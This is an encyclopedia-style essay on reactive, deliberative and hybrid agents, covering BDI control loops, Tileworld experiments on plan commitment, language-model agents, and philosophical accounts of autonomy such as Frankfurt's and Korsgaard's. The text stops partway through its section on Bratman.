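# Reactive and deliberative agents, and what marks autonomy in machines

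## What is meant by reactive, deliberative and autonomous

In computer science, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. This includes a thermostat, a chess program, a driverless car, and a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that books train tickets through a website. A reactive agent answers each stimulus with a fixed response, while a deliberative agent represents several possible actions and compares them before acting. Engineers call either kind of agent autonomous when it runs without a person controlling it. Many philosophers reserve the word for the more demanding capacity to govern oneself, and they disagree about what would show that a machine had it.

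The vocabulary came into wide use in the late 1980s, and its meaning has never quite settled. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, an early survey of the field, repeated a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no standard definition, although they sort designs into deliberative, reactive and hybrid, as the 1995 survey did.

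### Reactive, deliberative and hybrid agents

A reactive agent's present input determines its action, either alone or together with a few stored variables, and the agent does not compare possible futures. The thermostat is the standard example. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives its entire decision procedure in two rules: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is all right, turn it off. He reserves "purely reactive" for agents like this, which make no reference to the past. In his notation, a purely reactive agent is a function from the present state of the environment to an action, S → A, whereas an agent in general is a function from a sequence of states to an action, S* → A. The definition of "reactive" used here is wider than "purely reactive" and includes machines with a little memory, such as a lift that stores which buttons people have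 pressed, because storing a fact does not involve comparing outcomes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that start actions unprompted, points out that an agent which behaves the same way whatever it observes is not even reactive.

"Reactive" and related words have other uses that can mislead. Wooldridge and Jennings list "reactivity" among the properties of agents in general, meaning that an agent responds in good time to changes around it, which a deliberative agent can also do. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts reactive behaviour with proactive behaviour, which starts from the agent's own needs, as when a hungry person decides whether to cook, order a meal or go out. Proactive behaviour does not require deliberation. For example, a machine that returns to its charger whenever its battery runs low acts on its own need without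 comparing options.

A deliberative agent represents options and their expected results and selects among them before acting. A chess program does this when it tries out moves on an internal board, scores the resulting positions, and only then moves a piece. The definition does not depend on speed, so the comparison may take only a fraction of a second. In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings defined the term more narrowly, as an agent that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and decides by logical, or at least pseudo-logical, reasoning. That definition ties deliberation to one way of building a machine, but it also includes some agents that never compare options. Wooldridge describes a cleaning robot on a grid of nine squares that derives every action by logical deduction from a database of facts. Its rules dictate a single action for each situation (if there is dirt here, suck it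 up), and its designer has laid down the route in advance. Because the robot deduces its actions without comparing alternatives, it is deliberative by the 1995 definition and reactive by the one given above.

A hybrid agent has fast reactive parts, slower deliberative parts, and a rule for which of them controls action. A driverless car might plan its way across a city and still brake for a child in the road without consulting the plan. Wooldridge and Jennings note that designers often give the reactive part some precedence so that the agent can respond quickly to important events. Balancing the two is hard, and Wooldridge remarks that people rarely do it well either. He says some managers continue a project long after it has become pointless, while others never stay with one long enough to finish it.

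### Two senses of autonomy

Operational autonomy, the sense engineers usually intend, means working without human intervention during a task. Wooldridge and Jennings require that an agent operate "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over its actions and internal state. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers intend an agent to run without involving its user. On that definition, an agent's habit of seeking approval affects its autonomy, while its ability to change things through tools is part of a separate property, agency. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, when researchers in that field have made the concept precise, they have usually reduced it to a single scale of human involvement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and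 Governance*, find no standard way to measure how autonomous an AI agent is, and they propose adapting the graded levels that the car industry uses for automated driving.

Self-government means acting on aims, reasons or rules that are the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomous people as living by reasons and motives that are their own and do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. The idea owes much to Immanuel Kant, who contrasted obeying a law one gives oneself (autonomy) with obeying a law someone else imposes (heteronomy), as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

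Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive someone's own. One influential answer is that persons reflect on their desires and want to be moved by some of them and not by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Agency* traces this answer to a 1971 article by Harry Frankfurt. Even people can act without governing themselves. The same encyclopedia's entry on *Personal Autonomy* compares such a person to a political leader who holds office but has no real power.

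Some philosophers complain that the engineers' usage confuses autonomy with automatic operation. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains the complaint through the words' Greek roots. "Automaton" contains a word for movement and means something that moves by itself, whereas "autonomy" contains the word for law and belongs to a being that prescribes the laws of its own conduct. Spiegel doubts that the boundary is absolute, since learning algorithms already work more independently of their makers than a coffee machine does.

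A robot vacuum cleaner shows how much the two senses of autonomy differ. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe a model that learns a map of the room by wandering at random, checks the dust from time to time, and switches itself on or off depending on the dust level. It may run for weeks without anyone touching it, which makes it operationally autonomous. Chai and Railton grant that it has some claim to being an agent, though one with modest capacities.

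The cleaning robot does not govern itself, because no process inside it can endorse, question or drop its makers' goal of a clean floor. Having a goal set by others does not alone rule out self-government. A human cleaner also follows someone else's instructions, but can think them pointless, argue about them or resign. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a robot with all the capacities usually required of a moral agent could lack autonomy because of its history as a product of engineering.

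The vacuum cleaner is also a reason not to treat the two senses as ends of one scale. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) present such a scale, with simple machines at "no autonomy" and people at "full autonomy". If the manufacturer improved the vacuum cleaner so that it emptied its own bin and ordered its own spare parts, it would need less human involvement but would be no closer to having a view about whether floors should be clean. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related distinction between weak autonomy, in which an agent chooses the means to goals that others supply, and strong autonomy, in which it also sets its own goals and values. Even weak autonomy requires more than running without intervention, since a thermostat can run unattended for years without choosing any means.

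### What a marker is, and what to ask of one

Nobody can directly observe autonomy, or self-government, in a machine or a person, so arguments about it rely on markers. A marker is a property that people treat as evidence of autonomy, but it need not be what autonomy consists in. Similarly, doctors treat fever as evidence of infection without thinking that the fever is the infection.

The first of four questions to ask about any proposed marker of autonomy is whether it is necessary. If something could be autonomous without the marker, the marker's absence does not rule out autonomy, just as a normal temperature does not rule out infection.

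Wooldridge and Jennings consider whether being describable in terms of beliefs and desires is sufficient to make something an agent, and they quote a counterexample. One can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description fits the switch's behaviour but explains nothing, because we already have a simpler mechanical account. A property that a light switch shares cannot be enough to make something an agent, and the same kind of counterexample works against markers of autonomy.

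Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up agency, from representing the environment to acting without outside control. They suggest that each may vary continuously, so an agent is better described by its position on several dimensions than by its rank on a single scale. If a marker varies continuously, anyone who uses it to give a yes-or-no answer has to say where the threshold lies and why.

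Whether an observer can check how an agent works internally depends on what the observer has access to. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent when they would produce exactly the same possible histories in every environment, and he points out that every agent with an internal memory has an equivalent that is simply a function from past observations to actions. Two machines can therefore work differently inside and still always behave the same way. An observer who sees only their behaviour can never tell them apart, though one who can read their programs may be able to.

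Three proposed markers of autonomy dominate the dispute. The first is deliberation, which means representing alternatives and selecting among them before acting. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports that many disciplines regard this capacity as a hallmark of genuine agency. The second is the ability to recognise that a norm applies to oneself and still act against it, where a norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, not a physical or programmed limit on what it can do. The third is unpredictability, which means that a stated observer with stated information cannot foresee what the machine will do.

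### Four robots at a red light

An imaginary case shows how these properties differ. Four delivery robots, each carrying medicine that a patient needs urgently, arrive at a crossing. The road is empty in both directions, but the light will stay red for another 90 seconds. A detour over a footbridge would add 120 seconds to the journey.

Robot R has a fixed rule: at a red light, stop. It would stop in the same way with an empty box.

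Robot P compares routes and takes the quickest, but its designers have removed crossing on red from its options. It waits because waiting takes 90 seconds and the alternative takes 120.

Robot C draws a random number at every red light and crosses half the time. Its program contains no traffic rule and no estimate of delay.

Robot N's program explicitly represents the rule that robots ought not to cross on red, and it counts breaking that rule as equal to, say, 60 seconds of delay. Waiting for the light would delay N by 90 seconds and taking the footbridge would delay it by 120, so N crosses. If the light had only 40 seconds left, N would have waited.

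*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* describes human choices in similar terms, saying that people weigh a choice's drawbacks against the satisfaction they expect from it, and that norms and values enter into this weighing. A sceptic may reply that N only adds a penalty to a sum, which falls short of recognising an obligation. This objection matters a good deal for the norm-violation view. For the purposes of the example, N counts as recognising the rule because its program represents crossing on red as something it ought not to do, and not only as something that carries a penalty.

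All four robots have equal operational autonomy, since nobody intervenes at the crossing. None of them chose to deliver medicine. Any differences between them must therefore be in the properties below.

| Robot | At this light | Deliberates | Can violate a norm | Unpredictable to someone who knows its program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Waits | No | No | No |
| P | Waits | Yes | No | No |
| C | Crosses or waits, half the time each | No | No | Yes |
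| N | Crosses | Yes | Yes | No |

The observer in the last column knows the program and the sensor readings but not the outcome of C's random draw. This last condition matters because most computers calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, and an observer who also knew that value could work out C's next move.

The three properties do not always occur together. P deliberates but cannot break the rule. C crosses on red, which a police officer might well call an offence, but it has no representation of a norm that it could be acting against. N does break a norm, but an engineer with a copy of its program can predict how many seconds must remain on the light before it will. No robot in the table violates a norm without deliberating, so the table does not show whether that combination is possible.

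A bystander who watched the crossing once would have trouble classifying the robots, because R and P both stand at the kerb, and C and N both cross if C's draw favours crossing. Further trials would help. If the light stayed red for 150 seconds, P would turn off towards the footbridge while R stood still. In repeated runs under identical conditions, C would sometimes cross and sometimes wait, while N would do the same thing every time.

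## How reactive, deliberative and hybrid agents choose an action

Robot R stops at the crossing because its program links a red light to stopping, while Robot P waits because it has compared the routes and calculated that waiting would be quicker. Engineers have built far more capable machines on both principles. Whether such a machine deliberates depends on how it gets from sensor readings to movement.

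### Layered reactive control

Until about the mid-1980s, most designers of intelligent agents assumed that a machine should work out a plan before it acted. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) names the roboticist Rodney Brooks as probably the best known of those who then rejected this assumption. These critics argued that reasoning with symbols can require so much computation that an agent cannot finish in time to act. They also argued that much everyday behaviour seems to arise from fairly simple responses interacting with a complicated environment, rather than from abstract deliberation. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* likewise traces the rise of reactive designs to demonstrations that planning by search was intractable without major changes.

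In 1986 Brooks published a design for a mobile robot controlled by layers, each of which connects sensors to motors. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. It treats nearby obstacles as repelling forces, moves the robot in the direction of their sum, and stops it if something is directly ahead. The next layer makes the robot wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a new random heading, adjusts it for nearby obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the lower layer's command. A third layer looks for distant places the robot could reach and replaces the random headings with headings towards them.

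Brooks called this replacement of one signal by another "suppression", and it is how a higher layer overrides a lower one. The lower layers keep running, so if the exploring layer breaks down, the robot goes back to wandering, and if the wandering layer also breaks down, the robot still moves out of people's way. An engineer can therefore build and test the robot one layer at a time.

Suppose someone steps in front of the robot as it heads down a corridor. The sonar echoes return sooner, the repulsion grows, and the robot swerves. Once the person has gone, the repulsion fades and the robot resumes its heading. It does all this without recognising the person or representing the route it takes, although a bystander might say that it had planned a way round.

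The layers do not use a central model of the world. In his 1991 essay *Intelligence without Representation*, Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own model by sensing it again whenever it needs information. Lassiter and Bent summarise his position as the claims that intelligence is situated in the world, not in theorems, and that intelligent behaviour develops through an agent's interaction with its environment. Brooks's robot stored a few things, such as its current heading, so it is reactive, but not purely reactive in Wooldridge's sense.

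The robot also has no stored statement that collisions are bad. *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning* describes the goals of reactive planning as implicit and those of classical planning as explicit. Avoiding collisions is the robot's goal only in the sense that its designer built the lowest layer to do so. The robot therefore cannot weigh a slight bump against a faster delivery.

### From sense-plan-act to beliefs, desires and intentions

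A classical planning agent works in a cycle that roboticists call sense-plan-act. It turns its sensor readings into a description of the world, then gives a planner that description, a goal and a list of the actions it can perform. For each action, the list records when the agent can perform it and what it would change. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal, and the agent carries out that sequence. Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, calls the ability to make and execute plans the essence of a rational agent.

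The weak point of the cycle is the time between sensing and acting. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. While a delivery robot spends half a minute comparing routes on the assumption that a footbridge is open, someone may close it. Starting again with the new facts takes another half minute, during which something else may change.

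Their remedy came from Michael Bratman's philosophy of action, which treats intentions as commitments that limit further deliberation. Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) include Bratman's own example. A person's desire to play basketball this afternoon competes with their other desires, but once they intend to play, the matter is settled and they normally stop weighing the pros and cons. An agent that forms intentions therefore doesn't have to decide everything afresh at every moment. Rao (2013) adds in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* that classical planning only covers working out the means to an end. The agent must also decide how often to reassess its options and how long to keep to its plans.

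A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from stored beliefs, desires (possible goals) and intentions (goals it has committed itself to). Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out its control loop line by line. For a robot carrying medicine towards the footbridge, the loop runs as follows:

1. The robot takes a sensor reading and updates its beliefs. Its camera shows a barrier, so it now believes that the footbridge is closed.
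2. It decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it decides not to, it goes straight to step 6.
3. It generates options from its beliefs and present intentions, such as delivering this package first or collecting another one nearby.
4. It selects among the options and commits to one, which becomes its intention.
5. It checks whether its present plan still suits its intention and beliefs. If the plan no longer does, the robot makes a new one.
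6. It performs the first action in the plan, deletes that action from the list, and returns to step 1.

Step 2 matters most for how the agent behaves. In this version of the loop, the robot checks its plan only after it has decided to reconsider. If it decides not to, it will continue towards the footbridge even though it already believes that the footbridge is closed.

A deliberative agent deliberates on only some passes through the loop. The robot compares alternatives at step 4, and perhaps again at step 5 if its planner considers several routes. On every pass that skips those steps, it performs the next action on a stored list. Some BDI programs also consider norms when they select among options, but the order of the steps stays much the same.

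Bratman and his co-authors proposed a design, which later researchers named IRMA, for deciding when an agent should reconsider its plans. The agent discards any option that conflicts with its existing plans, unless a separate check called the filter override sends that option to full deliberation. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, stresses that the agent may still reject the option at that stage. The check must also use fewer resources than deliberation, since otherwise the agent could deliberate about everything without the check. The check will therefore sometimes be wrong, because if it always predicted what deliberation would conclude, the agent would not need to deliberate.

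Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette put the idea into practice in 1990 in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear around it. Cariani describes both halves of their agent. The override compares only the points on offer, and it fires when a new hole is worth more than the present target by some margin v. In the more sophisticated of their two versions of deliberation, the agent calculates a "likely value" for each hole:

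LV(h) = score(h) / [dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ)]

dist(a, h) is the distance from the agent to the hole, and the sum runs over the tiles needed to fill it. The doubling presumably accounts for the trip to each tile and back.

Suppose that v is 3 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points. The hole is 2 steps away and needs one tile, which lies 1 step from it, so its likely value is 5 / (2 + 2), or 1.25. A hole worth 9 points then appears 10 steps away, with the nearest tile 4 steps from it. The difference in points is 4, which exceeds v, so the override fires. Deliberation gives the new hole a likely value of 9 / (10 + 8), or 0.5, so the agent keeps its original target and gains nothing from the time it spent reconsidering its intention.

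### How a hybrid agent hands over control

A hybrid agent faces a similar problem on a larger scale, since it needs a rule for when its slower, deliberative part should take control. The simplest arrangement runs all the parts at once and ranks their commands, so that a driverless car's command to brake overrides its planner's commands. In another arrangement, the reactive part handles every situation for which it has a response and passes the rest to the deliberative part. A warehouse robot might steer round boxes without using its planner until it finds an aisle completely blocked.

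Both rules leave open whether thinking is worth the time it takes. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald addressed this in work that Schut and Wooldridge's survey calls discrete deliberation scheduling. The agent always has a default action ready, and it treats deliberation as a rival action with a value of its own:

value of deliberating = expected improvement in the action − cost of the time spent

If the value is positive, the agent deliberates; otherwise it performs the default action. Suppose a delivery robot already has a usable route, and a search for a better one would take 5 seconds. If one search in ten finds a route that is 30 seconds faster, the expected saving is 3 seconds and the robot should set off. If one search in three succeeds, the expected saving rises to 10 seconds and the robot should search first.

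Working out which piece of thinking would be most valuable can take a long time. Russell and Wefald therefore let the agent look only one step ahead and value each piece of thinking as if it were the last before acting. The survey also describes a method by Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean, in which the agent divides the available time among its problems, using procedures whose answers improve the longer they run. For example, a route planner of this kind can supply a rough route after one second and a better one after ten.

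### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plan is partly an empirical question. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, were the first to study it systematically in simulation. Using a simplified Tileworld, they varied how long an agent kept to a plan before deliberating again. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, a "cautious" agent reconsidered at every step, and others fell in between. Cariani objects to the label "bold" and calls these agents stubborn, since boldness could equally mean readiness to change plans.

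Later authors usually report the result as a simple reversal. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011), for example, states that bold agents did better in fairly static worlds and cautious agents in highly dynamic ones. The reason seems to be that reconsidering wastes time when the world hardly changes, while plans soon go out of date when it changes quickly.

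Two later experiments show that this summary leaves out an important condition, the time planning takes. Schut and Wooldridge repeated the comparison on a 20 by 20 grid, where every hole was worth 10 points and the agent scored simply by reaching a hole. They ran 25 trials, and each run lasted 15,000 time-steps. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and set the time needed to make a plan at 0, 1, 2 or 4 time-steps. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

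When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change reached about 28. As planning took longer, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it made a new plan after every step. If each plan takes 4 time-steps, a bold agent needs 14 time-steps to reach a hole ten steps away (4 for planning and 10 for walking), while a cautious agent needs 50.

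Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, ran a larger test in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to maintain their fuel supply and could stockpile tiles. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time-steps for each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The gap was small when the world changed slowly, widened as change sped up, and then narrowed again.

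Her significance tests follow the same pattern. The t-value, which measures how large a difference is relative to chance variation, was 1.1 at the slowest rate of change, 7.0 at a rate of 20 and 0.7 at the fastest rate of 60. The difference at the two extremes could easily have been due to chance. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because an agent with a lucky run of events could complete every task, while both agents failed at nearly everything in the fastest world.

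Pollack explains the peak by two effects that grow as the world speeds up. Time spent reasoning does more harm, which favours commitment. But missed opportunities also matter more, because an agent that completes only a few tasks needs to choose them well. She also found that more commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point, and that less commitment eventually stopped hurting.

Pollack's results seem to contradict the claim that cautious agents do better in fast-changing worlds. The most likely explanation is that reasoning always took her agents time, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent clearly overtook the bold one when planning took no time. Frequent reconsideration therefore helps in a fast-changing world only when reasoning takes little time. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* reports that a more cautious design did better in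 a fast-changing simulation, but describes its results as only "somewhat consistent" with the 1991 findings.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that chose for itself when to reconsider. It divided its average distance from all squares on the grid by the estimated number of holes that had appeared since it last deliberated. If its target was closer than the result, it carried on; otherwise it deliberated. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, the result would be 5, so the agent would keep going towards a target 3 steps away but deliberate again if the target was 8 steps away.

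When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious one however fast the world changed. When planning took 4 time-steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves. Oddly, it kept to its plans for less time as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge attribute this to the world being able to change more while the agent plans.

They claim that this design makes agents more autonomous, because the agent, rather than its designer, sets its level of commitment while it runs. This is reasonable in the operational sense, since nobody has to adjust the agent when the world speeds up. Cariani doubts that the agent is reasoning about its own reasoning. It compares a distance with a ratio that its designers chose somewhat arbitrarily, and he sees little in this beyond a basic test of the surroundings. A thermostat also compares two numbers, but the agent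 uses the result to decide whether to deliberate.

All these experiments used small artificial worlds, and none tested agents whose deliberation could go wrong. In Schut and Wooldridge's version, deliberation meant finding the nearest hole, which the agent always did correctly. Deliberation can go wrong in agents that plan with language models, and how often they replan still matters. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) reports tests of a language-model planner that works alongside a partner. The agent replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted what it believed about that partner. In one setting it replanned 2.0 times per episode on average and earned a reward of 1,533. Three less selective rules made it replan 43, 119 and 169 times, for rewards of 1,490, 1,480 and 1,510. Some of those rules scored higher in other settings, but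 none did so consistently.

Replanning can also disrupt other people who have arranged their own affairs around the old plan, a problem Tileworld leaves out. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) contrasts plans with machine parts, since replacing a worn part with a different one inconveniences nobody. The same paper cites recent work on "plan thrashing" and guards against it. A thrashing agent keeps switching plans, much as the cautious agent of 1991 did.

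### What the 1995 classification found wrong with each type

In their 1995 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings found difficulties with all three types of agent. Lassiter and Bent restate the two they found in deliberative agents. The agent has to translate the real world into an accurate and adequate symbolic description, and it has to represent complicated real-world processes in symbols and reason with them. It has to do both in time for the results to be useful. A driverless car, for instance, has to turn camera images into "child at the kerb" and work out what the child may do next before it reaches the child.

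They complained that designers in 1995 had no general method for building reactive agents and had to construct each one by hand, often through long experimentation. Lassiter and Bent add that other researchers have found that purely reactive agents can act only in situations the designer has fully considered in advance. Brooks's robot, for example, will steer round an obstacle of any shape but has no layer for dealing with a locked door.

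Hybrid agents were meant to combine the strengths of reactive and deliberative agents, but Wooldridge and Jennings found them ad hoc. Designers had good practical reasons for combining particular parts, but no deep theory of how to do it. When several parts compete in real time to control one machine, it is also hard to describe the whole mathematically or to prove anything about it.

Translation has since become much easier. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* says that machine learning lets machines interpret images and speech almost as well as people do. It treats linking perception to reasoning and decision as the harder problem now, and notes a shift from single networks that handle everything towards designs with separate parts for perception, memory and decision. Hybrid designs are therefore still in use, and how their parts should share control is still an open question.

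### Why explicit symbols no longer sort agents well

Definitions published in 2026 differ in how they separate reactive from deliberative agents. Lassiter and Bent stay close to the 1995 definition of a deliberative agent and describe a reactive agent as one with condition-action rules and no internal representation of its environment. Companies that sell agents tend to omit the distinction. Lassiter and Bent quote Anthropic's description of agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which mentions neither symbols nor comparing options.

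*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classifies agents as reactive or proactive by what prompts them to act. It considers most present systems more reactive than proactive, even when they plan, use tools and check their own progress, because an outside event such as a request or a schedule activates them. This distinction is useful, but it concerns how a task begins, not how the agent chooses its actions during the task. For example, a travel agent who books flights only when a customer walks in may still think hard about which flight to choose.

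*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* describes systems that learn to predict how the world will change, and argues that prediction is not enough for deliberation. To decide what to do, an agent must also evaluate the possible outcomes and choose among them.

This suggests why the old test, which counts an agent as deliberative if it reasons with explicit symbols, sorts current systems badly. A learned planner can represent possible futures as long lists of numbers, score them, and pick the action that leads to the best one. This is what a chess program does, but the planner fails the test because it contains no logical sentences. Wooldridge's cleaning robot passes the test, but it doesn't compare anything. Language models are even harder to classify, because they take in and produce words, which are symbols, but calculate with numbers.

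A better test looks at what the agent does with its representations. It turns the earlier definition of a deliberative agent into three conditions that the agent must meet before acting:

- it represents at least two options;
- it represents an expected result for each of them;
- its choice depends on how those results compare, so that it would have chosen differently if the comparison had come out differently.

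Robot P meets all three. If an engineer changed its estimate for the footbridge from 120 seconds to 60, it would take the footbridge. Robot R has no such estimate to change. The test does not involve symbols or the number of steps. It applies to one decision at a time, so the same machine can pass it on one decision and fail it on the next.

| System | Reasons with explicit symbols | Compares expected results before acting |
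|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge's cleaning robot | Yes | No |
| Planner that scores futures represented as numbers | No | Yes |
| One pass through a language model | Unclear | Not by design |
| Model that writes a chain of thought | Unclear | Only if it weighs alternatives and its choice depends on the result |
| Language-model agent that plans, acts and revises | In part | When it chooses between plans |

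### Where language models fall between reactive and deliberative

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a single pass, it takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A model doing this is close to Wooldridge's purely reactive agent, if the text counts as the present state. The calculation also runs through the network in one direction, without loops, which matters for some formal measures of autonomy.

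The model assigns a probability to thousands of tokens and then selects one, but this need not mean that it compares options as a deliberative agent does. The probabilities measure how well each token continues the text, and they need not represent what would happen if the model wrote it. Training that rewards good results makes the distinction less clear, because the probabilities then reflect which outputs earned rewards in the past. However, a person's habits also reflect past rewards, and we do not usually say that someone who brakes out of habit has deliberated. A large network might still have learned to compare possible continuations within a single pass. Its general design does not rule this out, so researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out.

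A chain of thought is text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. Each sentence becomes part of the input for later passes, so the model can list three trains, note when each would arrive, and then pick one. If the choice depends on the written comparison, the model meets all three conditions. Whether written reasoning affects a model's actions in this way is a separate experimental question.

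The length of a model's text does not show whether it deliberates. A model that multiplies two large numbers on paper may write fifty lines without considering an alternative, so under the test it resembles the cleaning robot. Two short sentences can be enough if they weigh a fast train against a cheap one.

A language-model agent runs the model in a loop with tools, so that its outputs act on files, websites or other systems. *PreFlect* (2026) describes one organised much like the BDI cycle. Before acting, the agent checks its plan for likely failures, using a record of planning errors. It then carries out the plan and takes in new observations. If progress stalls or a step proves impossible, it works out why the plan no longer suits the situation, writes a new one, checks that for risks too, and continues. The condition about stalled progress serves the same purpose as step 2 in the BDI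 loop, and it makes the agent fairly bold, since the agent keeps its plan until something goes wrong.

Such an agent both reacts and deliberates. If a web page fails to load and the agent simply tries again, as it does after every such failure, it is reacting. It deliberates when it considers a second website and a phone call, estimates what each would achieve and selects the better one. The case is less clear when the agent writes a single new plan and adopts it because it has no other. It may have thought about whether the plan would work, but it has not chosen among options, so it does not count as deliberating unless keeping the old plan or giving up was a real alternative.

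Planning may not be worth the effort, even for a capable agent. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) studies an agent that must find food every day on a grid where barriers and food may move overnight. A good map makes the task fairly easy, but building one takes time, and the agent can sense very little of its world. A designer might sensibly prefer a simple reactive rule for such an agent.

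The functional test involves changing an expected result while keeping the rest of the situation the same. For robot P, this means altering one number in its program. If a model writes out a chain of thought, an experimenter can edit the text so that the fast train arrives at nine instead of seven, and see whether the model still books it. If the model chooses in a single pass, it writes no estimate to edit, and the experimenter would first have to find out whether one exists among the network's internal numbers.

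## The view that deliberation before action marks autonomy

At the red light, robot P deliberates and robot R does not, but this alone does not show that P is closer to governing itself. The usual argument is that a being that cannot stop and consider its impulses does whatever the strongest impulse or latest stimulus makes it do. Being able to stop and consider gives a being the opportunity to refuse, so if it goes ahead anyway, the action belongs to it in a way that a reflex does not.

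Deliberation in this sense involves slightly more than comparing expected results. Kapitan's *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* defines it as practical reasoning that aims at choosing a course of action, and adds that deliberators must presume two or more courses are open to them. The presumption may be false, as when a woman deliberates about leaving a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. P makes a thin version of this presumption when it lists the footbridge as available, even if someone closed it a minute ago.

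### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard (2024), in *The Sources of Normativity*, the text of lectures she gave in 1992, bases the case on the structure of the human mind. She argues that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, so its desires are its will. Human beings can also turn their attention to their desires. A person who feels an impulse to act can step back and look at it, and the impulse then stops dominating them. They have to decide whether the desire is really a reason, and as long as they go on reflecting, they cannot act until they have decided.

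On her account, a desire that survives this scrutiny is a reason. But scrutiny needs a standard, and someone who took the standard from outside would still be obeying something other than themselves. She therefore follows Kant in concluding that a free will must give itself a law, and that a principle passes the test if the person could will it as a law. One of her examples comes from Plato. "I will refuse to return your weapon, because I want it for myself" fails the test, while refusing because the owner has gone mad and may hurt someone passes it. The person keeps the weapon in both cases, so an observer who knew only this could not tell which principle the person had acted on.

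Korsgaard argues that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power. We don't always do what we conclude we should, and when we ignore our conclusions we punish ourselves with guilt and regret. She also distinguishes reflection from being thoughtful. Some people are more thoughtful than others, but all of them have the kind of mind that makes thoughtfulness possible.

Frankfurt's 1971 example of two drug addicts, summarised in teaching notes from Pomona College, is a test case for the view that deliberation marks autonomy. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him, but it does. The other addict never considers the matter. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a creature with desires but no preference about which of them moves it to act, and puts all non-human animals and young children in the same class. Both men take the drug, and both may plan carefully how to get it,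 because Frankfurt allows that a wanton can be rational.

This counts against P. P compares routes but never considers whether quick delivery should motivate it, so in Frankfurt's terms it is a rational wanton. The same is true of a chess program, however well it plays. Frankfurt and Korsgaard care about deliberation over one's own motives. Neither would count deliberation about means, which engineers have known how to build for decades, as a sign of self-government.

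An engineer could add the missing level, but the machine would seem no more autonomous than before. Suppose P gives speed a weight of 0.8 and a smooth ride a weight of 0.2, and its designer adds a second number that rewards P for keeping the weight on speed above 0.5. P would then have, in a mechanical sense, a preference about its own preferences. In 1975, Gary Watson raised a similar difficulty for Frankfurt's account of people. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it is not obvious why it should represent the person when the first one does not.

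Korsgaard can answer Watson, since she thinks a person endorses a desire by the standard of a law and not merely by having another desire. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, his reply to her lectures, Thomas Nagel asks why the reflective self has to decide anything at all. We observe many things about ourselves, such as our mortality, that call for no decision. The question is especially relevant to machines, because a program can print out its own goals and weights and carry on exactly as before. If Korsgaard is right, a person who looks at a desire has to decide what to do about it, so a program that only monitors itself is not yet stepping back.

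### Plans, the gap and the interval before action

Bratman bases his account of self-government on his view of intentions as commitments, which also inspired the BDI agents. Suppose someone who tends to send angry replies to emails adopts a policy of never treating anger as a reason to reply. The policy settles in advance which of her desires will count, and it still holds next month, though she can revise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that such "self-governing policies" have the authority to speak for the agent, partly because they help hold the agent's identity together over time.

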